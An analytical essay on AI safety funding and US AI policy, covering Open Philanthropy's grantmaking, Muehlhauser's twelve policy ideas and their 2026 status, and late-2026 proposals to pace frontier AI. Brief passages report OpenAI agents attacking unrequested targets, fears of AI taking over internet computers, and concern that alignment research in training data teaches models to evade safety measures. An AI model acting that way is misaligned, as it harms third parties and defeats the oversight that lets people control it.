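Lack of interest is therefore no longer the main constraint. Watney expects the limit to be people rather than money, especially grantmakers and policy entrepreneurs with good judgment. Coefficient Giving writes in its letter that some people it tries to hire could earn millions of dollars a year at AI companies. The growth figures count people, jobs and dollars, so they show that the funder carried out the plan, but not whether the fellows improved any policy.

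In 2025, Open Philanthropy explained these choices in *Our Approach to AI Safety and Security*, by Alexander Berger and Emily Oehlsen. They quoted Muehlhauser's 2020 questions about regulation and the speed of AI progress, and said this uncertainty had led Open Philanthropy to pay for academic research, new institutions and training, and to back people who disagreed with each other. For example, it had funded both the group that found language models could help untrained people develop new pathogens and a RAND team that found no substantial increase in the risk of a biological attack.

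Berger and Oehlsen still saw "substantial uncertainty and expert disagreement" in 2025, and grouped the current work under three aims:

- **Visibility** means knowing what the most advanced AI systems can do and what risks they pose, for instance by testing models for dangerous abilities.
- **Safeguards** are technical and policy measures to prevent the worst outcomes.
- **Capacity** means having enough skilled people and effective organizations to respond.

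Visibility and capacity continue the 2021 approach. Safeguards go beyond it because some of them are laws, and a funder that supports a law needs some confidence that it will do more good than harm.

### Influence without a settled agenda

Politico's 2023 report described the fellowships as a way for a billionaire's network to steer Congress. Several critics thought the focus on long-term dangers would distract lawmakers from present harms. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, worried about neglect of bias, misinformation and privacy, and argued that a licensing law would entrench the leading companies. Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight said that congressional fellows should not work on issues in which their funder has a policy interest. Lazzaro (2023), summarizing the story in Fortune, wrote that Open Philanthropy was "covertly wielding influence across Washington".

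The funder's links to AI companies strengthened the criticism. Moskovitz had invested in Anthropic in 2021, and Muehlhauser was one of its four board members. A spokesperson for Open Philanthropy replied that Muehlhauser had no financial interest in the company and that Open Philanthropy played no active role in choosing, training or placing fellows. Moskovitz promised to put any returns from Anthropic into his philanthropic work. Horizon's director, Remco Zwetsloot, said that the program did not pursue particular policy goals or screen applicants for belief in long-term risks. However, Open Philanthropy had written in a 2022 document that the fellowship would consider people who shared its interest in global catastrophic risks, but that it did not expect any particular worldview.

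"Covertly" seems too strong, since Horizon's website named fellows and their placements, and other groups also pay for technology fellows in Congress. The conflict of interest is more serious, because the funder hoped to influence AI policy and its main donor owned a stake in an AI company. Muehlhauser's uncertainty about goals is only a partial defense. A funder with no settled agenda has less to lobby for, but it also gives the public no specific position to examine or oppose.

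The story also damaged the credibility the plan was meant to build, which Muehlhauser wanted to be "both deserved and perceived". The Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* later revisited Horizon's origins and its seed money from Open Philanthropy. In 2023, a former chair of the congressional ethics office called for fuller disclosure by each fellow, which would have been an easy precaution.

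Even well-chosen experts may not help much. Marsh, who thought that more expertise in government carried a small risk of harm, also warned that hiring can go wrong because federal salaries are low, administrations may demand political loyalty, and managers who know little about AI can confine new staff to narrow roles. He added that some self-described AI strategists mainly want power. He recommended small teams with broad responsibilities, especially in the White House and the Commerce Department.

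### Research or advocacy?

Other critics shared the funder's fears about AI but thought the field had spent too long preparing. Jason Green-Lowe ran the Center for AI Policy, which drafted model legislation and lobbied for it. In the 2025 series *An Activist View of AI Governance*, he estimated that the United States had at least three AI governance researchers for every advocate. Using public websites and LinkedIn, he counted about 203 full-time researchers and 56 advocates.

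Green-Lowe argued that this was backwards, because research changes what AI companies do only if somebody persuades lawmakers to act on it. An extra researcher therefore adds little when there are few advocates to use the work. He listed eleven ideas that, as far as he knew, nobody had developed far enough to enact. For instance, GovAI had proposed in 2020 that AI companies promise to share extreme profits with the rest of humanity, but no one had written a clause that a company could put in its charter.

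He also answered Muehlhauser directly, writing that deep uncertainty had been reasonable when the field was new, but that by 2025 people knew enough to support basic rules such as outside audits. He argued against waiting because legislation is slow. Even a bill introduced in May 2025 with massive support might not produce working rules until about October 2027, and a movement that still had to build that support might not change companies' behavior until 2030.

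The count is rough. Green-Lowe did not publish his list of names, left out his own staff of ten, and was partly raising money for his organization. Job titles can also hide advocacy work. In April 2023 Jeff Alstott, an information scientist at RAND, told members of the Omidyar Network, an outside network of policy groups, that he had shared a licensing proposal with about 40 congressional staffers, which is advocacy by most definitions. Green-Lowe roughly adjusted for researchers who do some advocacy and still found a ratio of nearly three to one.

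In a review that Rethink Priorities commissioned, Michael Dickens also concluded that advocacy was neglected. His review relies partly on Green-Lowe's count, so it is not independent confirmation. He added that by the time experts agree on how to govern AI, it will probably be too late. He was not very worried about imperfect laws, because legislatures can amend them. Flynn, however, had warned in 2017 that laws are easier to start than to reverse.

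The case for caution is that failed advocacy can do more harm than failed research. *And the need for more AIS advocacy work* points out that unsuccessful research usually wastes effort, while advocacy can make AI a partisan issue or lock in flawed rules. Dickens replied that his earlier research had found that peaceful protests increase public support, and he reasoned that milder advocacy is unlikely to backfire. He admitted that some people he respects think advocacy backfires by default, and that he did not understand why they think so. He also believed that much past advocacy had done harm by telling people that AI was important, which encouraged them to build it.

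A ratio of researchers to advocates can't show whether more people should move to advocacy, because the value of advocacy depends on the law it promotes. Suppose a campaign raises a bill's chance of passing by 10 percentage points. If the law would bring an expected benefit of 40 units, the campaign is worth 4 units. If the law would do 20 units of expected harm, the same campaign does 2 units of expected harm, and a more skillful one does more. Green-Lowe's case is therefore strongest for proposals that have already survived serious criticism. For those proposals, a short timeline is a good reason to move people from research to advocacy.

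### Building institutions that can adapt

Watney proposed a way to prepare without settling every goal first. He thinks some disputes over AI policy come from conflicting values, which democratic politics has to resolve, but many come from different predictions about the future. For the latter, he recommends building institutions that can learn quickly, have the authority to act, and keep mistakes fixable. His examples include more expert staff for Congress, independent auditors of AI companies, and a body that investigates AI accidents as the National Transportation Safety Board investigates plane crashes.

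He describes a reversal among safety researchers as evidence that firm rules are premature. Two or three years before 2026, most wanted developers to include alignment research in training text so that models would understand what people want. The emerging view in 2026 was that developers should leave this research out, because it can teach a model to evade the safety measures it describes.

Watney also wants proposals ready in advance, because major policy tends to come in bursts. The United States created NASA within a year of the Soviet launch of Sputnik. After a comparable shock in AI, he argues, lawmakers without well-tested proposals will panic, overreact or accept rules that industry has written. Governments had about 25 years to build the main institutions of nuclear arms control and will probably have far less time for AI.

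This is a better hedge than career-building alone, because an institution keeps its knowledge when people leave. But a capable agency can also carry out a bad policy efficiently. The auditors and congressional experts Watney proposes would provide some protection against that, as would his preference for bipartisan coalitions. He says there is "essentially no downside" to funding the Center for AI Standards and Innovation at about the level Fist and colleagues want. But he co-founded the Institute for Progress, where they work, so their agreement is little extra evidence for the funding.

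Coefficient Giving, an early supporter of that institute, announced on July 9, 2026 that it had hired Watney as its first managing director of public policy. According to Coefficient Giving's *Introducing Our New Managing Director of Public Policy, Caleb Watney* (2026), Muehlhauser had helped recruit him to take over US AI policy, and renamed his own team "AI Governance & International Policy". Muehlhauser's team may still make some US grants, but the organization hopes Watney will eventually handle all of them. Someone will have to decide which proposals are good enough to include in Watney's stock of ready proposals, a judgment Muehlhauser found so difficult in 2021.

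## When to back specific policies

In April 2023, a month after OpenAI released GPT-4, Muehlhauser made a first attempt at choosing specific policies to back. He opened *12 Tentative Ideas for US AI Policy* (2023) by quoting his 2021 doubts about intermediate goals. He wrote that much had changed since then, and listed twelve US policies that he guessed would reduce existential risk. He thought the United States generally over-regulated, but he considered ambitious rules justified for AI because half of the experts who answered a survey saw a reasonable chance that it would lead to extremely bad outcomes, such as human extinction.

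Muehlhauser cautioned that none of the ideas had received enough scrutiny, and that any of them might do more harm than good even if his general picture of AI was right. He said many experts opposed each one and, as far as he knew, nobody had worked out any of them in enough detail to put into effect. The post left out most of his reasoning and, he wrote, "isn't intended to (and shouldn't) convince anyone".

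Muehlhauser also disclosed that he sat on Anthropic's board. This mattered because several of the ideas, licensing in particular, would have directly affected the company. He left the board in May 2024.

### The twelve ideas and their record

Some of the ideas have since become law outside Washington. The European Union's AI Act has applied to the most powerful general-purpose models since August 2025. California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed that September, requires large AI developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report serious safety incidents to the state. President Biden's October 2023 executive order required companies to report very large training runs and computing clusters, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

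Congress had passed none of the main bills on advanced AI by early December 2026. The FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin proposed in July, would require risk assessments, independent audits and incident reports, with duties that vary by developer size, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). The AI Incident Reporting Act would cover even models that companies use only internally.

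Two other proposals go further, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties.

In the table, "frontier models" are the most capable general models of their time.

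| Idea | Purpose | Record by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Export controls on frontier models | Keep the riskiest models from spreading | Withdrawn: a federal rule of January 2025 on exporting model weights, which the Trump administration dropped that May |
| 2. Security features on advanced chips | Verify compliance, limit use, allow remote shutdown | Proposed: the Chip Security Act, for location checks |
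| 3. Chip tracking and licenses for large clusters | Show the government where computing power is | Withdrawn: Biden's reporting rule for clusters |
| 4. Licenses to develop frontier models | Show the government who is building them | Law: the EU requires notice of the largest models. Withdrawn: Biden's reporting rule for training runs. Proposed: the MONITOR Act |
| 5. Information security rules | Prevent theft of models | Law: security duties in the EU, disclosure of security practices in California |
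| 6. Safety tests, some by an independent auditor | Find dangers before they cause harm | Law: tests in the EU, disclosure of risk assessments in California. Proposed: audits in the July FRONTIER Act |
| 7. Funding for specific kinds of alignment research | Help safety methods keep up with AI's abilities | Policy: Trump's 2025 AI Action Plan called for a research program on understanding and controlling AI |
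| 8. Funding for defensive security research | Prevent theft of models | Partly funded: a federal contest from 2023 to 2025 for AI that repairs software flaws |
| 9. A narrow antitrust exemption | Let rival developers cooperate on safety | Not adopted |
| 10. Incident reporting | Track harms and near misses | Law: the EU and California. Proposed: the FRONTIER Act and the AI Incident Reporting Act |
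| 11. Clear liability for developers | Give them a reason to invest in safety | Law: new EU rules start on December 9, 2026. Proposed: the SAFE AI Act |
| 12. Rapid shutdown of large clusters | Stop a dangerous model in an emergency | Vetoed: California's SB 1047 of 2024, which included a shutdown requirement |

Muehlhauser expected effective global regulation to start with the United States, which would then persuade other countries to follow. But the EU and California moved first, and they mainly adopted the ideas about testing, security and reporting. The ideas about controlling computing power have made little progress, although he thought much of the rest depended on them. If nobody tracks chips, a developer can train a model on undeclared ones. This matters little while the leading developers are well-known companies and the rules are mild, but it would matter more if the rules became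 strict enough to be worth evading.

The US government can sometimes act without a licensing law. Fist and colleagues mention that it restricted deployment of Anthropic's Claude Fable after the model's public release in 2026.

A national law could also leave the country with weaker rules than it has now. In June 2026 Obernolte and Representative Lori Trahan published a draft that would have overridden state AI laws for three years, and a safety group objected that it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). If such a law replaced SB 53 with lighter duties, it could do net harm even if it required some of the measures on Muehlhauser's list. Trahan's later revision of the FRONTIER Act would leave stronger state laws alone, Transformer reports, but it sets no binding federal safety standards.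 So even someone who is sure that incident reporting is good has to check how a bill treats state laws before deciding whether to support it.

### Clarity or urgency

Muehlhauser's post shows some signs of greater clarity. He wrote that its twelve policy ideas had received far more scrutiny than he could show, and that experts had begun to draft details. But he published the post because recent advances had led many people to ask him for policy ideas, and he still thought that any of the twelve might backfire.

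Acting on such guesses can still be reasonable, depending on how long the opportunity to act will last and how easily a later government could undo a mistake. Suppose a law has a 60% chance of bringing 100 units of benefit and a 40% chance of doing 100 units of harm. Passing it now has an expected value of 0.6 × 100 − 0.4 × 100 = 20 units. If legislators instead wait until researchers learn whether the law is good, and pass it only if it is, the expected value is 60 × (1 − w), where w is the chance that the opportunity disappears in the meantime. Waiting is better if w is below two thirds.

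Now suppose legislators would repeal a harmful law after it had done a quarter of its damage. Passing the law now is then worth 0.6 × 100 − 0.4 × 25 = 50 units, so waiting is better only if w is below one sixth. Both results overstate the case for waiting, because they assume research will find the answer, and Muehlhauser had seen years of research make little progress.

This makes reporting rules fairly safe to support early. Biden's order lasted 15 months before Trump ended it with a signature, which suggests that Flynn's 2017 warning that laws are hard to reverse applies much less to executive action. The drawback is that good executive rules are just as easy to reverse.

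The list also became dated in a way that more study of the twelve ideas could not have prevented. Muehlhauser was mostly worried about dangerous models spreading, and he gave that as a reason for export controls, licenses and both security proposals. By 2026 much of the concern had moved to what companies do with models they have not released. The AI Incident Reporting Act would require a report when an internal model shows, unprompted, that it can materially speed up AI research. Rules that apply only when a company sells or exports a model would not cover this.

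### A goal that changed sign

In a footnote to the 2023 post, Muehlhauser wrote that a year earlier he had weakly favored policies that boost American AI, such as subsidies for chip factories and funding for AI research. New analyses had since led him to expect, again weakly, that such policies would do net harm, partly because they would probably bring transformative AI sooner. He added that more analysis could change his mind back.

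When a policy has large benefits and large harms, a small revision to either estimate can change whether it does more good than harm. If a stronger American position is worth 50 units and the lost preparation time does 45 units of harm, the subsidy has a net benefit of 5 units. If the estimated harm is a fifth higher, at 54 units, the subsidy does 4 units of net harm. Someone could estimate both effects to within 20% and still support the wrong side.

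The CHIPS and Science Act of August 2022 provided $39 billion to support chip manufacturing in the United States. A funder who had campaigned for the act because of Muehlhauser's earlier view could not have taken that money back when Muehlhauser changed his mind. His preference was weak both before and after the change, so it would have been a poor reason to campaign either way.

He thought skilled immigration might be an exception, since it moves talent between countries without creating more of it. But he was unsure about that too, because the same people might advance AI faster in the United States than elsewhere.

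### Cowen's objections

The economist Tyler Cowen reprinted the list in *Ideas for regulating AI safety*, a post on his blog Marginal Revolution, and criticized parts of it. He could accept some of the ideas if regulators applied them liberally, noting that new iPhones need regulators' approval without much harm to progress. But he saw the chip security features as a plan for "a complete surveillance society, at least as far as computers are concerned". He expected them to drive activity underground, and complained that the fears behind the list had never been modeled.

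Muehlhauser's proposal covered only "cutting-edge" chips, and the chips used to train frontier models sit mostly in data centers. But he wanted features that could monitor, limit or remotely shut down a chip, and a government might later apply them to ordinary computers. A narrow legal definition of the covered chips would help, and so would technology that proves a fact about a chip's use without exposing the data on the chip. According to Fist and colleagues, no such technology was mature in 2026.

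The concern about underground activity is weaker for the largest training runs, which need huge clusters that are hard to hide, and stronger for controls on finished models. Fist and colleagues estimate that the American lead is short, so customers cut off from an American model can soon find a close substitute, often from a developer not subject to American law.

Cowen also asked why Muehlhauser proposed so many regulations while letting existing government support for AI off "scot-free". Muehlhauser's footnotes partly address this, since he leaned against new subsidies there and guessed that a national research cloud would be unhelpful. But he proposed no cuts to the military and university research that Cowen had in mind, which has the same drawback as new programs if shorter timelines are bad.

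The complaint about missing arguments is fair, and Muehlhauser acknowledges the gap in the post's caveats but doesn't fill it. More sympathetic readers made similar requests. In the comments on Lizka's 2023 repost, *12 tentative ideas for US AI policy (Luke Muehlhauser)*, MathiasKB wanted a separate detailed post on each idea so that people with different views could criticize it, and Vasco Grilo asked whether Open Philanthropy planned to share any of its reasoning. Muehlhauser was candid about his doubts, but outsiders still could not tell which considerations had moved him from "we don't know" to a list of policy ideas.

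Critics of AI regulation disagree about which of the twelve ideas is worst. Cowen opposes developer liability, but David Sacks, President Trump's former AI adviser, wants product liability to keep AI companies in check and opposes an approval regime, as Constantin (2026) reports in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*.

### Should AI progress go faster or slower?

In 2021 Muehlhauser listed the speed of AI progress among the basic questions that divided veterans of the field. He partly answered it in footnotes in 2023, writing that a law whose only benefit is to slow AI might provide useful extra time. One example is a law that stops developers from relying on "fair use" to train on copyrighted text. But he thought it was more important to create the ability to slow AI during the most dangerous period, and most of his twelve ideas would help with that.

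People can agree on this even if they disagree about how fast AI development should go today. A shutdown switch is worth having even if nobody ever needs it, provided it is cheap and nobody misuses it. In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies made a similar request in the open letter *Pacing the Frontier*, which asked the US government to support an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development.

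Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, went further that September in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He argued that companies should start slowing down now because AI had begun to speed up its own development and a group of OpenAI's agents had carried out cyberattacks on targets that nobody had asked them to attack. Amodei worried that within 6 to 12 months a similar group might be able to take over many of the internet's computers. He proposed that evaluators work inside AI companies, that companies in democracies agree on safety standards and limits on speed, and that governments then seek agreement with authoritarian states.

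Amodei thinks a slowdown made little sense in 2023, because models were then too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of later ones. He compares the attempt to studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. Researchers can learn far more from current models, so he believes an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

That argument is persuasive for alignment research but leaves out other uses of time. Governments could have spent the years after 2023 training inspectors and developing ways to check whether a rival is keeping an agreement. Fist and colleagues cite an optimistic count that barely 50 people worldwide were working on such verification in 2026. They warn that without better verification, "pacing" could become a euphemism for pausing. The ability to slow down later that Muehlhauser describes needed years of preparation, much of which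 had not happened.

### The autumn 2026 proposals

In November Amodei turned his plan into principles for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He calls for risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators inside companies, speed limits to prevent full self-improvement, and pacing of the most advanced AI. The government could block risky training, and a company might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to build the next one. Amodei still rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first.

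On November 30, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, they call it imperative to keep building smarter AI, but argue that even a perfectly aligned system could be beyond human control if it were far beyond human understanding. Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* that the limits could loosen as safety methods and human abilities improve. Unlike Amodei's waiting periods, which would limit how fast AI improves, OpenAI's limits would restrict how capable it becomes, even if it improves slowly.

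Such a cap needs a measure, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested perplexity, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and lower is better. A model that gives each actual next word a probability of 1 in 10 has a perplexity of 10, while one that gives each a probability of 1 in 5 has a perplexity of 5.

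Jared Kaplan of Anthropic objected in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that the measure misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. He also thought it would push companies to use more reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful results. A company could then stay under the cap by making its model much better at hacking or research without improving its text prediction.

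Sacks called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios's *AI leaders beg* (2026), meaning that it would let a leading company shape the rules to suit itself. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* reports his more specific objection that a proposed threshold of 10²⁵ computing operations is about 100 times below the level of leading models and would burden smaller developers. A higher threshold, or duties that grow with a company's size as in the FRONTIER Act, would solve much of that problem.

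The conflict of interest is harder to remove. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, noted that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public when Amodei, its chief executive, proposed slowing the race. A leading company may gain from rules that hold everyone to the same pace. But Karpf agreed with Amodei that commercial competition makes the dangers worse, and he objected mainly to letting the industry police itself. An independent regulator would address Karpf's objection better than that of Sacks, who distrusts approval regimes.

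### What people agree on, and what they don't

By late 2026 the Institute for Progress and the leaders of Anthropic and OpenAI accepted that developers should meet safety conditions before AI advances much further. Letting outsiders see what happens inside AI companies also had wide support. Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators, and Amodei wrote that the White House Accord on Super Intelligence had advocated similar steps across the industry. Fist and colleagues want government staff inside the companies, and the SAFE AI Act would require evaluators there.

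People still disagree about whether to slow AI development now. Fist and colleagues at the Institute for Progress find good evidence that AI is taking over more AI research, but they think it is less clear how much this will speed up progress or cause severe risks. They are not certain that a slowdown would do more good than harm, especially if the government carries it out badly. Their version of a slowdown would set risk thresholds in advance. A company that crossed one would move staff and computing power from the riskiest research to safety work and to spreading the benefits of existing AI. They also argue that better defenses against cyberattacks and pandemics would let AI advance further before a slowdown became necessary.

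The antitrust exemption on Muehlhauser's 2023 list was meant to address the legal problem raised by cooperation between companies. Amodei wrote in September that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and will need government support. An exemption limited to joint safety research might not cover an agreement to release models more slowly, which looks much more like a cartel.

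Others reject the premise. Sacks told CBS News, in *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*, that fear of AI was "becoming a panic". According to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026), Trump's opposition to regulation was one obstacle to agreement in Congress that September. Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that none of the eleven bills had reached the House floor by September 17. Terry (2026) wrote in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* that Amodei's November proposals met a "chilly reception outside Anthropic".
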